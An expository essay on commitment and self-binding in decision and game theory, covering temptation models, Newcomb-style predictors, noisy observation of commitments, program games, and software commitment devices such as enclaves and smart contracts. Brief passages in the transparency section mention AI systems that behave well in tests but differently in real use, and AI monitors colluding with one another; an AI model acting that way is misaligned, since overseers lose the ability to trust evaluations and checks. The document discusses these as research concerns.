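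Many economists treat this as a game between successive selves. Monday's self, the leader, chooses which options to pass on, and Tuesday's self, the follower, picks her favorite. Monday's self values {$10, $15} at 5, because Tuesday's self will take the $10, and values {$15} alone at 6. The proof about options fails at the same step as before, because removing an option changes what somebody else does. But Monday's self gains at the expense of Tuesday's self, who gets an option worth 7.5 to her instead of 10.

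The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of rational self-binding. *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek 2007) gives Elster's definition, on which an agent commits herself by acting now so that she will have fewer options later than she otherwise would. Binding herself must also be easier than sticking to the plan without help.

Elster later gave more weight to the role of other people. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he noted that people precommit against anger, but also precommit to anger in order to get their way. Only the first makes sense for someone alone on an island. He had also come to doubt that countries write constitutions mainly to bind themselves, after the historian Jens Arup Seip objected that in politics people only try to bind others. Elster thought this too stark but closer to the truth, and pointed out that Ulysses had also constrained his rowers by putting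 wax in their ears.

### Temptation without a second self

Gul and Pesendorfer explain self-binding without assuming that preferences change. In their example, a person decides in the morning where to have lunch. She would rather eat a vegetarian meal than a hamburger, but at lunchtime she will crave the hamburger. She may prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers even if she would resist them, because resisting is unpleasant.

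They give each option x two numbers. The first, u(x), is what the option is worth if it is the only one available, and the second, v(x), is how tempting it is. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max over A of [ u(x) + v(x) ] − max over A of v(x).

At lunchtime she chooses the item with the highest u + v. Self-control lowers her utility by the gap in v between the most tempting item on the menu and the one she chooses.

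If the vegetarian meal has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 3, a menu with only the vegetarian meal is worth 10, and one with only the hamburger is worth 4. If both are on the menu, she chooses the vegetarian meal because its u + v is higher (10 against 7), but the effort of resisting the hamburger lowers the menu's value by 3, to 7. If the hamburger's v were 8 instead, she would give in, and the full menu would be worth 4, the same as the hamburger alone.

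A condition called Set Betweenness separates such people from standard decision-makers. If someone likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then the menu that combines them must be no better than A and no worse than B. For a standard decision-maker, the combined menu is just as good as A because it still contains the best item. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that preferences over menus satisfy Set Betweenness and three more familiar conditions (a complete and consistent ranking, continuity, and the usual treatment of lotteries) exactly when the formula produces them for some u and v.

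In the limiting case where self-control is impossibly hard, Gul and Pesendorfer's model predicts the same behaviour as Strotz's, but the two models have different implications for welfare. Strotz's model has several selves and yields a clear judgment about welfare only when all of them gain, so removing an option can never be a clear improvement. Gul and Pesendorfer's model has one person with one set of preferences, and she is better off without the hamburger on the menu. The option theorem fails for her because an option's value depends on what else is available, even though nobody responds to her choice of menu.

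Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that Set Betweenness is too restrictive. Gul and Pesendorfer themselves mention that temptations might add up. Someone might cope with a menu that has a hamburger or a menu that has cake, but find a menu with both worse than either. Set Betweenness rules this out because only the most tempting item matters in the formula. Both sides accept that a tempted person can want fewer options, but they disagree about how to describe temptation.

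### Environments that predict the agent

A person's options can also affect her environment if something in it predicts her choices. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a traveller stranded in the desert who cannot deceive anyone. A passing driver will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him when they arrive. She has no money with her, and once in town she will have no selfish reason to pay.

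Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her, the fare is $1,000, and the driver reads people correctly nine times out of ten. If she would pay, he takes her with probability 0.9, and she expects 0.9 × $999,000, or $899,100. If she would refuse, he takes her only when he misjudges her, and she expects $100,000. Being someone who would pay has the higher expected value as long as the driver is right slightly more than half the time. If she could sign an enforceable contract in front of him, she would be certain to get the lift and gain $999,000. She benefits from giving up the option to refuse, even though refusing would be best for her once she was in town.

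Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, replaces the driver with a predictor who has no interest in the outcome. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted she would take it alone, and nothing if he predicted she would take both. His predictions are right 99 percent of the time.

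Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by the outcome the agent should expect if she learns she has done it, which makes taking the opaque box alone worth $990,000 and taking both boxes worth $11,000. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes. Whether or not the money is already in the opaque box, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. A causal decision theorist therefore takes both and usually leaves with $1,000.

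She would still bind herself if she had the chance early enough. Suppose the predictor will examine her tomorrow, and today she can make it impossible for herself to take both boxes. Doing so causes him to expect her to take only one, and therefore to put the $1,000,000 in it. Her expected payoff rises from $11,000 to $990,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the restriction. Once he has made his prediction, the same restriction would only cost her $1,000. A causal decision theorist in the desert reasons the same way. She signs the contract if one is available, but without it she wouldn't pay once she reached town, so the driver probably leaves her behind.

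Predictors can also make free information harmful. Schwarz describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before she chooses, and the predictor has taken this offer into account. If she looks, she will want both boxes whatever she sees. So if she is the sort of person who looks, the box is probably empty. Under evidential decision theory, she should therefore not look.

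In a different example, a causal decision theorist chooses between a black box and a white one, and can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A predictor put $1 in the black box if he expected her to look, and otherwise put $2 in the white one. She thinks the two predictions equally likely. If she doesn't look, she takes the white box and expects $1. If she looks, then whatever the weather, she concludes that he probably foresaw it and takes the black box, which she valued at only 50 cents before looking. Good's proof allows for what she might see through the window, but not for what she learns about the boxes from the act of looking.

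### Whether a better way of deciding makes binding unnecessary

Some philosophers think the traveller needs no contract, because a rational person would simply pay. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. An agent adopts the best plan and then carries it out because she adopted it, even if she would choose differently were she starting afresh. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, leads to a similar conclusion. Under this theory, an agent follows the policy that would have been best before she learned anything about her situation. In town, she still compares $899,100 with $100,000 and hands over the $1,000, even though she knows she is already safe.

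Defenders of causal decision theory reply that by then paying gains her nothing. She benefited from the driver's expectation that she would pay, and nothing she does now can change that. They agree that it is better to be someone who will pay, and would take a pill to become one, but they don't think this makes the payment itself rational. Both sides agree about who gets out of the desert, so they disagree only about whether rationality applies to single acts or whole policies.

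Verbeek argues that a plan can hold a person to a decision, whereas Elster thinks only an external device can. In Verbeek's example, Ulysses is a commuter who plans to go home to Penelope but knows he will want to join his friends when he passes a bar called the Sirens. Elster would have him take another route. Verbeek thinks that deciding to go home is enough, and that Ulysses could still go into the bar but would be irrational to do so. He rejects Scott Shapiro's suggestion that a genuine decision removes the other option. If it did, anyone could cure weakness of will just by deciding, and nobody could criticize Ulysses for ending up in the bar.

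Verbeek holds that a plan can rest partly on reasons that no longer apply when the time comes to act. Ulysses has such a reason because he distrusts the judgment he will have outside the bar. An eleven-year-old boy who finds girls repulsive, and expects to change his mind, has no such reason to bind his older self, because what is good for him may really change. The traveller's case is harder because she expects no lapse of judgment in town, and her reason for planning to pay is the lift, which she will already have received by then. Verbeek's general view allows such a reason, but the argument from distrust doesn't support it.

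Even if resolute or updateless agents are right to pay, they benefit from being willing to pay only if the driver can recognize them. Suppose he can't tell travellers apart and gives lifts to half of them. Those who would pay then expect $499,500 and those who would refuse expect $500,000, so being willing to pay loses an agent $500 on average. An updateless agent who knew this would refuse too. Telling the driver her principles wouldn't help, because a traveller who meant to refuse would say the same. An updateless agent doesn't need a contract to make herself pay, but she still needs some way to show the driver how she decides.

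The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between advanced AI systems, mentions the argument that updateless agents don't need commitments in the usual sense. It leaves the question open and treats the resolution to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment itself. This seems sensible when the agent deals with others, because they need evidence of what it will do whether it has made a resolution or signed a contract.

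Conitzer and Oesterheld consider an AI system that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, an ordinary possibility for software. Evidential decision theory favours cooperation, since the copy will presumably do the same and each will get 3. Causal decision theory favours defection, because neither program's choice affects the other's, and each gets 1. A causal decision theorist who could add one instruction before the program was copied would have it cooperate with its copies. In both cases, cooperation requires the program to identify its opponent as a copy.

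## What the other side must observe for a commitment to work

In Conitzer's two-by-two game, player 1 gains by committing to Down because player 2 sees the commitment and replies with Right. In practice, player 2 may see it imperfectly, since a spy can misread a document and a network can garble a message. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of committing first.

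### A small chance of error

Suppose player 1 irrevocably chooses Up or Down, and player 2 then receives a report of her choice that is correct 99 percent of the time. There is no equilibrium in which she always chooses Down. In such an equilibrium, player 2 would expect Down, so he would treat a report of "Up" as an error and play Right after either report. Player 1 could then get 3 instead of 2 by choosing Up, so she would not choose Down.

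If player 1 always chooses Up, player 2 replies with Left after either report, and Up is player 1's best choice against Left. This is an equilibrium, and each player gets 1, as if they had moved at the same time.

The argument holds even if the report is 99.9 percent accurate. As long as either report can follow either choice, a follower who is already certain of the leader's choice learns nothing from the report. With perfect observation, a report of "Up" can't be a mistake, so the follower answers it with Left, which deters the leader from choosing Up. Bagwell proved that the noisy game has the same pure equilibria as the simultaneous game whenever the follower always has a single best reply.

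Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. They proved that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small.

In Conitzer's game, player 1 chooses Down with probability 0.99 in this equilibrium, so a report of "Up" is equally likely to be true (0.01 × 0.99) or false (0.99 × 0.01). Player 2 is indifferent between Left and Right after that report, and he plays Left about 51 percent of the time. After a report of "Down" he always plays Right. If player 1 switches from Down to Up, she gains one point whatever he does, but her chance of getting Right falls by 50 percentage points. Right is worth two points more to her than Left, so this drop cancels the gain. She expects about 1.99 points, compared with 2 under perfect observation.

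Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed every equilibrium of Bagwell's example, in which the players have the same incentives as in Conitzer's game. When the follower observes the leader's move with 99 percent accuracy, there are three equilibria. The leader never commits in the first, rarely commits in the second, and nearly always commits in the third. Turocy notes that Bagwell had already pointed out the third.

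This equilibrium exists as long as the report is at least 75 percent accurate. In Conitzer's game, player 1 expects 1.875 points at 90 percent accuracy and 1.5 at 75 percent. Below 75 percent, choosing Down raises her chance of getting Right by less than one half, even if player 2 believes every report, and that increase is worth less than the point she loses by choosing Down.

Noisy observation of commitments can do more damage when there are many players. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that a little noise may eliminate some of the noiseless game's pure subgame-perfect equilibria. But except in games with special ties between payoffs, the noisy game always has an equilibrium whose outcome is close to a subgame-perfect outcome of the noiseless game.

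Choosing between Bagwell's answer and van Damme and Hurkens's depends on how sure player 2 is of player 1's choice before he sees the report. In Bagwell's pure equilibria he is completely sure, so he treats any unexpected report as an error. In van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium, he doubts player 1 exactly as much as he doubts the report. His doubt could also have a source other than player 1 randomizing in just the right proportion, which may seem odd when she is indifferent between her choices. Suppose player 1 always means to choose Down but slips and chooses Up 2 percent of the time. If the report is 99 percent accurate, "Up" is then about twice as likely to be true as false, so player 2 replies to it with Left, and player 1 has good reason to aim for Down without deliberately randomizing.

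### How people treat an unreliable report

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested these predictions on economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Their game has the same incentives as Conitzer's, so this report uses his names for the moves. The leader earned 4.80 German marks if she chose Down and the follower replied with Right, but only 3.20 if she chose Up and the follower replied with Left. If she chose Up and the follower still played Right, she earned 6.40.

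Forty students played in each of three sessions, half as leaders and half as followers. They kept their roles for five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. In one session, followers saw the leader's choice. In the other two, the leader hid her choice in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. Depending on the number, the experimenters wrote either the true choice or the false one on the outside. This report was wrong 1 percent of the time in one session and 10 percent in the other. Another 22 students later played ten rounds with reports that were wrong 10 percent of the time.

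| Chance of a wrong report | Leaders choosing Down in the first round | Leaders choosing Down in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1 percent | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10 percent, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10 percent, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

With 10 percent noise, play in the first round somewhat resembled what Bagwell's result suggests, but leaders moved towards commitment as they gained experience. Perfect observation did not produce the most commitment in the end. Huck and Müller suspect that students in that condition became bored with such a simple game and tried something different.

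Followers mostly believed the report. In the noisy sessions, fewer than 8 percent of those who read "Down" replied with Left, although the pure equilibrium requires all of them to do so. Leaders learned to expect this, which made Down worth choosing.

The leaders' last-round choices are compatible with van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium, but the followers' part of it is hard to test because few followers ever read "Up". Across all rounds with 10 percent noise, followers who read "Up" replied with Left 74 times out of 84, or 88 percent of the time, while the mixed equilibrium requires only 62.5 percent. The comparison is rough because many leaders still chose Up in the early rounds, but it suggests that followers trusted the report and did not make fine calculations about it. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), the published version of the experiment, covers four levels of signal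 quality and also finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

### When looking costs something

A commitment can also fail because the follower chooses not to observe it. Suppose player 2 can see player 1's choice perfectly, but only by paying a small fee. If he is certain that she will choose Down, he saves the fee and plays Right, so she prefers Up. Again the only pure equilibrium is the one without commitment.

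Conitzer's game also has a mixed equilibrium that preserves the leader's advantage. If the fee is 0.01, player 1 chooses Down with probability 0.99, which leaves player 2 just uncertain enough for looking to be worth the fee. He looks half the time and otherwise plays Right without looking. Choosing Up then gives her 1 if he looks and 3 if he doesn't, for an average of 2, the same as Down.

Many standard economic games lack this escape. In *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), Morgan and Várdy show that a small observation cost in these games leads to the same equilibrium payoffs as if the follower could not observe at all. Their examples include firms that compete on quantity or on price. In the textbook quantity game, where price falls linearly with output and each unit costs the same to make, the leader has a single best quantity however often the follower looks. She therefore doesn't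 randomize, so the follower has nothing to find out and doesn't pay to look.

Morgan and Várdy also find that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational. They use quantal-response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but sometimes choose worse ones. A leader who makes mistakes gives the follower a reason to check, as the slips do in Bagwell's game. In their earlier laboratory experiment on observation costs, from 2004, leaders kept most of their advantage when looking was cheap and lost it when it was expensive. Followers looked less often as the price rose, which does not match the mixed equilibrium. In Conitzer's game, for example, the follower looks half the time at any sufficiently small fee.

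### Contracts that outsiders cannot see

People often commit by hiring someone else to act for them. Player 1 could pay an agent a bonus for playing Down, and if player 2 reads the contract, he will reply with Right. If the contract is secret and player 2 expects Down, she would do better to pay the agent for playing Up. Choosing a secret contract is then like choosing a move in the simultaneous game, so she loses the advantage of committing. Michael Katz examined secret contracts in 1991, and Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai later studied unobserved delegation.

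Showing player 2 a contract doesn't make a commitment credible if player 1 could have signed another one that cancels it. Software has the same problem, because the program an owner shows need not be the one she runs. Remote attestation addresses this by having secure hardware sign a statement about which code it is running.

Secret contracts can still support a threat. In the coin game, player 1 could secretly pay an agent to trigger the disaster unless she receives the coin. If player 2 believes she has done so, he hands over the coin, and the agent never triggers the disaster. Neither player would gain by acting differently, so this is an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, player 2 expects no contract and keeps the coin, so player 1 signs nothing. She cannot move him from the second equilibrium to the first by signing a contract, because he cannot see whether she has signed one.

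Even the equilibrium with the threat fails if hiring the agent costs anything. Once player 1 was sure that player 2 would give in, she would save the money by not hiring the agent. He would foresee this and keep the coin. Bagwell's argument also applies to Conitzer's game, because player 1 loses a point by keeping the commitment to Down, even when it works.

Sometimes others can check a commitment only after the fact. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments whose breach others can detect by observing how the game was played. A court or the fear of a bad reputation can then enforce them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think that almost any outside enforcement requires such detection. For example, a court can see whether a country sent its navy, but it would struggle to check what goals a negotiator had in mind.

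If a player commits to probabilities, the other side must observe more than her move, because one move doesn't reveal the odds behind it. If player 1 promises to play Up 49 percent of the time, the players can tie her choice to a public random draw, so that anyone can check whether she played what the draw required.

### Choosing not to look

A follower who would do better not to see the leader's commitment can try to avoid seeing it. In Bizzotto and colleagues' quantity game, a leader who can commit to any quantity keeps the follower out of the market. If the follower can show the leader beforehand that he will not learn her quantity, the game becomes simultaneous and he makes a profit. To do this, he has to make himself unable to look, or at least make looking expensive. If he could look for free, she would commit anyway and expect him to look.

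Ignorance can protect against threats in the same way. Suppose player 2 in the coin game shuts off every channel through which he could learn about the disaster device, and player 1 knows this. Building the device then can't change his decision, and it would ruin her too if he kept the coin. If she expects him to keep the coin, she doesn't build the device.

She must know that he can't receive the threat. If she thinks her message got through, she may set up the device, and he will then trigger the disaster by keeping the coin because he heard nothing. Once the device might exist, he is better off looking, because he can then hand over the coin and avoid ruin. So before she decides whether to make the threat, he has to commit to not looking, and she must observe that commitment too.

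Ignorance does not protect a player from someone who would carry out the harm anyway, such as the householder who really wants to call the police. It can also leave a player worse off, because shutting out threats may mean missing promises too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma played in turn, player 1 cooperates only because she knows that player 2 has bound himself to reward her cooperation.

### Paying to simulate a program

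When one player is a program, the other can observe it by running a copy. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer study games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other before acting. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe this work as a study of when the option to simulate creates a new equilibrium that is better for both players than any in the original game.

In a small trust game, a customer decides whether to give a job to a program written by someone else. If she refuses, she and the program's owner both get 0. If she accepts and the program is honest, both get 1. If it cheats, she loses 1 and the owner gets 2. When she can't simulate the program before deciding, the owner submits one that cheats, so she refuses.

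Now suppose she can simulate the program, which lowers her payoff by 0.1, and accept only if it is honest. In one equilibrium, the owner submits an honest program 90 percent of the time, and she simulates it half the time and otherwise accepts it unchecked. Her expected payoff is 0.8 whether or not she simulates. An honest program earns its owner 1. A cheating program earns 2 if she accepts it unchecked and nothing if she simulates it, so it also earns 1 on average. Both players are better off than they were without simulation.

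The owner cheats less often as simulation gets cheaper, and only 1 percent of the time when it costs 0.01. Cheating can't disappear completely, because the customer would then stop checking. The old equilibrium also survives, because if every program cheats, simulating one only wastes money. The customer therefore refuses without simulating, and the owner has no reason to become honest.

Kovařík and colleagues found games in which the option to simulate an opponent makes both players worse off. A player known to simulate her opponent also becomes the follower, so the opponent can use a program to threaten her.

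### Programs that partly know each other

Even observation that usually fails can support cooperation. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) consider players who believe their plans might leak before they act. In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other, and each thinks a plan to sue may leak and provoke a lawsuit in return. If being sued costs 100 times as much as suing earns, a leak probability slightly above 1 percent is enough to deter both.

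In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player who plans to defect gets 1 instead of 4 if the plan leaks and the other player defects in return. Cooperating is then better if the probability of a leak is above one third. This result depends on what each player believes the other would do after a leak and doesn't require anyone to publish a program.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study players who submit programs to act for them. Each program receives a belief about its opponent, which lists the programs it might be facing and the probability of each. With full transparency, the belief gives the actual opponent a probability of 1. With no transparency, the belief is the same whoever the opponent is.

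However much a program learns about its opponent, the information cannot enforce cooperation unless it changes when the opponent's behaviour changes. Suppose that each player could always replace her program with another that takes any action she likes but looks the same to her opponent. The pure equilibria of the program game then provably lead to exactly the same outcomes as those of the original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect. Tests of AI systems can have a similar weakness, because a system that can distinguish a test from real use can behave well in the test and differently afterwards.

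Duclaux and colleagues used a Prisoner's Dilemma in their experiments. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Players chose from eight programs.

| Program | What it does when it knows its opponent |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the opponent would do against CooperateBot |
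| DBot | Does the opposite of what the opponent would do against DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if it would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |
| DupocBot | Cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it |
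| CupodBot | Defects only if it finds a proof that the opponent will defect against it |

With full transparency, players always cooperate in some equilibria, always defect in others, and both cooperate 11 times out of 18 in the one remaining equilibrium. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players must use DupocBot at least one ninth of the time, because it cooperates with itself and nobody can exploit it.

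Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics to see which equilibrium a population would reach. In this model, programs meet at random, and those that earn more than average become more common. All 1,000 populations, which started with random mixtures of the eight programs, ended in full cooperation. CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot all survived in 955 of them, since they always cooperate with one another.

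They then made the beliefs less precise. In one set of experiments, a program's belief gave more weight to programs that behave like its actual opponent, and in the other, to programs whose code is similar to the opponent's. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. Each program also had a caution level. At a level of 0.8, for example, a program cooperated only if its belief gave a total probability of at least 0.8 to opponents it would cooperate with if it knew their identity.

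Cooperation needs some transparency. DupocBot would cooperate with three of the eight programs, including itself. If it knows nothing about its opponent, it gives those three a total probability of 0.375, so it defects if its caution level is any higher, even against a copy of itself. As transparency rises, two copies of DupocBot each become more confident that the other is DupocBot, until that confidence exceeds their caution level and they cooperate.

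Full cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With beliefs based on behaviour and a caution level of 0.8, players always defected in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. The table gives the lowest transparency at which this happened for each caution level.

| Caution level | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
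|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs based on behaviour | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Beliefs based on code | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

Below these levels, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling and both players cooperated about 20 percent of the time. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency, and a transparency of 0.99 was not enough. Mutual defection was always an equilibrium, but no population settled on it once full cooperation was possible.

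Duclaux and colleagues are interested in AI systems assigned to check one another. Cooperation between such systems would be collusion, so their designers might want to limit what the systems can learn about each other.

The exact thresholds depend heavily on how the programs use their beliefs, and in particular on how much confidence they need before they cooperate. In both sets of experiments, whenever transparency is above zero, the actual opponent is the most probable program in the belief. A program that simply acted on the most probable opponent would therefore identify it correctly every time. Programs that reason better might cooperate with much less information.

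The choice of programs matters too. With full transparency, Duclaux and colleagues repeated the simulations using seven, ten and twelve programs. All populations still reached full cooperation with seven and twelve, but only 97.5 percent did with ten. The set of ten included a program that defects against DupocBot and cooperates with everyone else, even DefectBot. This gives DefectBot an advantage over DupocBot, and 23 populations were still defecting when the simulation ended. Duclaux and colleagues did not repeat the partial transparency experiments with other sets of programs, so nobody knows how far the thresholds would move.

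The results also depend on an unsolved question in logic. How DupocBot treats DBot and EBot depends on whether a proof that another proof search has failed can be short enough for DupocBot to find. The thresholds assume that it can't. If it can, 95.9 percent of populations still reach full cooperation under full transparency. With partial transparency, however, the higher caution levels no longer have a single threshold. Cooperative equilibria appear at some low levels of transparency, disappear as transparency increases, and then return.

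## How software is shown to others and made binding

The customer in the trust game could simulate a program before hiring it, because the model took for granted that the program she tested was the one that would do the job. In practice, somebody has to establish this. Suppose an insurer promises to pay travellers $200 automatically whenever their flight lands more than three hours late, and shows them a program that does so. A traveller who wants to rely on the promise has four questions to settle:

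1. What does the code say? It might contain an exception for bad weather.
2. Is this code what runs? The insurer could show one program and use another.
3. Can the insurer stop or replace it? A storm that delays a thousand flights would be a tempting moment to do so.
4. Does it control the money? A program that only sends a request to the accounts department doesn't bind the insurer.

The table shows how far one can answer these questions with each of five devices. Only the zero-knowledge proof is new here. It is a short mathematical proof that someone carried out a computation correctly, and it doesn't reveal the secret data used in the computation.

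| Device | What the code says | Whether it runs | Whether the owner can stop or replace it | Whether it controls what is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published source code | Yes, if readers can understand it | No | No | No |
| Remote attestation | No, it only identifies the code | Yes, if the hardware is sound | It reveals a replacement but can't prevent a shutdown | Only if the necessary keys exist nowhere else |
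| Smart contract | Yes, if readers can understand it | Yes | Yes, and the owner can't unless the code allows it | Yes, for assets on the blockchain |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Yes, for one finished computation | No | Only together with a contract |
| Deposit | No | No, but cheating becomes expensive | No, but stopping can become expensive | Only the deposit itself |

### Published code and hashes

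Source code is the text that programmers write, and publishing it answers the first question if the program is short enough to understand. Before a computer runs this text, a compiler translates it into a binary file that people can hardly read. Two compilers may produce different files from the same source because they insert the time, folder names or their own version number. A reproducible build removes these differences, so everyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same file.

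People can compare such files by their hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The traveller, or an expert she trusts, can compile the insurer's source code and compute the hash of the program the insurer should be running. But she can't look inside the insurer's computer, so she has no hash of the program it is actually running to compare with hers.

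### Remote attestation

A secure enclave, which is an isolated part of a processor, can provide the missing hash. The machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter the enclave's memory, even with full control of the operating system. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how remote attestation works.

When the enclave loads the program, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement. After producing an answer, the program requests a document from the hardware containing the measurement and a second hash, which covers the input and the answer. The hardware platform signs this document with a protected key, and a chain of certificates links the key to the chip manufacturer or cloud company. The traveller verifies the signature, compares the measurement with the hash she computed from the published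 source, and checks that the second hash matches her input and the answer she received. She should also put a fresh random number in her input, because otherwise the insurer could send her an old but genuine document.

The insurer can still unplug the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI can support each other, explains that the operator may also be able to restart an enclave from an earlier saved state. Suppose a program is allowed to spend $1,000 in total and has spent it all. If the operator restores a state saved before the purchases, the program has no record of them and can spend another $1,000. Some systems prevent this by having enclaves on several machines keep track of one another's latest state. Others record the latest state on a blockchain, but Allen and colleagues cite research showing that designers often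 get this wrong.

Whether the program controls any money depends on who has the account's private key, which is needed to sign any transfer on a blockchain. If the program generates that key inside the enclave and never reveals it, nobody else can spend the money. The insurer could still switch the machine off for good, but it would then lose whatever was left in the account. An insurer that has kept a copy of the key can empty the account whatever the program does.

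Enclaves also differ in how much they protect. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), Intel's SGX protects selected parts of an application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Nvidia's version extends the protection to the graphics processors that run large AI models. A larger enclave makes it easier to move an existing AI agent inside, but anyone who relies on the attestation has to trust more code.

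### When the owner has the machine

Enclaves are built to resist hostile software and are much weaker against someone who can open the computer. The first version of SGX had stronger memory protection, but Intel and AMD gave some of this up in their server products to protect terabytes of memory with little loss of speed. Allen and colleagues point out that Intel's own documentation describes this trade-off.

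In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on these server products. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, needed about $50 of equipment. It exposed memory that SGX was supposed to protect and defeated attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, cost less than $1,000 and extracted an SGX machine's attestation key. TEE.fail, from a team that included researchers at the same two universities, also cost less than $1,000. It extracted attestation keys from newer Intel and AMD systems, including ones with TDX, and undermined attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors.

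Secrecy and attestation therefore both failed. Losing attestation is worse for anyone relying on a commitment, because someone with a stolen key can sign a statement that a program is running in an enclave when it is running on an ordinary computer or a different program is running instead. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to withstand physical attacks. AMD said it did not plan to provide a mitigation.

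That reply makes sense for a business that rents computers from a cloud company, because the business mainly fears hackers and curious administrators, and the cloud company keeps its machines in a guarded building. It is less reassuring when the enclave is supposed to restrain its own operator. An insurer that keeps the server in its own basement has the motive and the opportunity to open it. If the insurer instead rents the enclave from a company with no interest in the outcome, travellers have more reason to trust it, but they depend on that company's guards as well as on the chip. Allen and colleagues mention recent work that links an attestation to evidence that the machine is registered and located in a secure data centre.

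A flaw in Intel processors known as ÆPIC Leak let attackers extract secrets and forge attestations using software alone. A manufacturer could also work with a spy agency to sign attestations for a fake enclave, and nothing in the design would expose this.

### Code that runs on many computers

A blockchain runs on many computers, called validators, so it doesn't depend on any single machine. Its public record lists all transactions in an agreed order, and each validator computes the results by running the same smart contracts on the same inputs. If the insurer puts a contract on the blockchain and pays money into it, the contract can hold that money and pay it out by its own rules, and the insurer can't stop it by switching off its own computers.

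The code may still allow someone to intervene. Allen and colleagues describe organizations that govern themselves by votes on a blockchain. Many have a security council that can overturn a vote, and trusted individuals often hold the keys to the treasury. A traveller would therefore have to check whether the insurer's contract lets anyone withdraw the money or change the rules.

A contract also cannot read data from outside the blockchain, such as the time a flight landed. It needs an oracle, a service that delivers outside data to the blockchain. The French insurer AXA used one to supply flight data for Fizzy, its flight-delay insurance product. An oracle can show that the data came from a particular website, but not that the website was right.

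Blockchains are public by default, so everyone can see what goes into a contract. Every validator also repeats every step, which would make running a large neural network on a blockchain far too expensive. Someone can instead run the neural network elsewhere and send the result to the contract. The contract accepts the result if it comes with a valid attestation or zero-knowledge proof, or if nobody successfully disputes it.

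### Proofs of computation

Suppose the insurer also decides claims for lost luggage, using a private neural network. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. The insurer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to these weights, which, like a hash, ties the insurer to them without revealing them. For each claim, the insurer runs the network and produces a proof that the network with those weights gives that decision for that claim. The customer checks the proof against the published commitment, the claim and the decision. Checking the proof takes much less computation than running the network, so a smart contract can also do it and pay only if the proof is valid.

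The customer learns nothing about the weights, but she knows that the insurer used the network it committed to, and she doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer. The disadvantage is that producing the proof takes a lot of computation. Allen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which producing a proof took about a minute on a powerful server for networks with only 18 million parameters, while large language models have billions. Running a language model with 8 billion parameters in an enclave adds less than 7 percent to the computing time, and the overhead is close to zero for larger models. Designers usually have to round a network's numbers to make proofs practical, so the version covered by the proof can give different outputs from the original.

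Another method needs less computation because it checks only a sample of the values. The provider commits to the weights and to every intermediate value in the computation. The customer picks an output at random and traces one path back through the network, checking the values at each layer. This adds only milliseconds. It can catch a provider who secretly substitutes a cheaper model, because a model that behaves differently enough also has different intermediate values. The method is not yet secure against a provider who invents the values.

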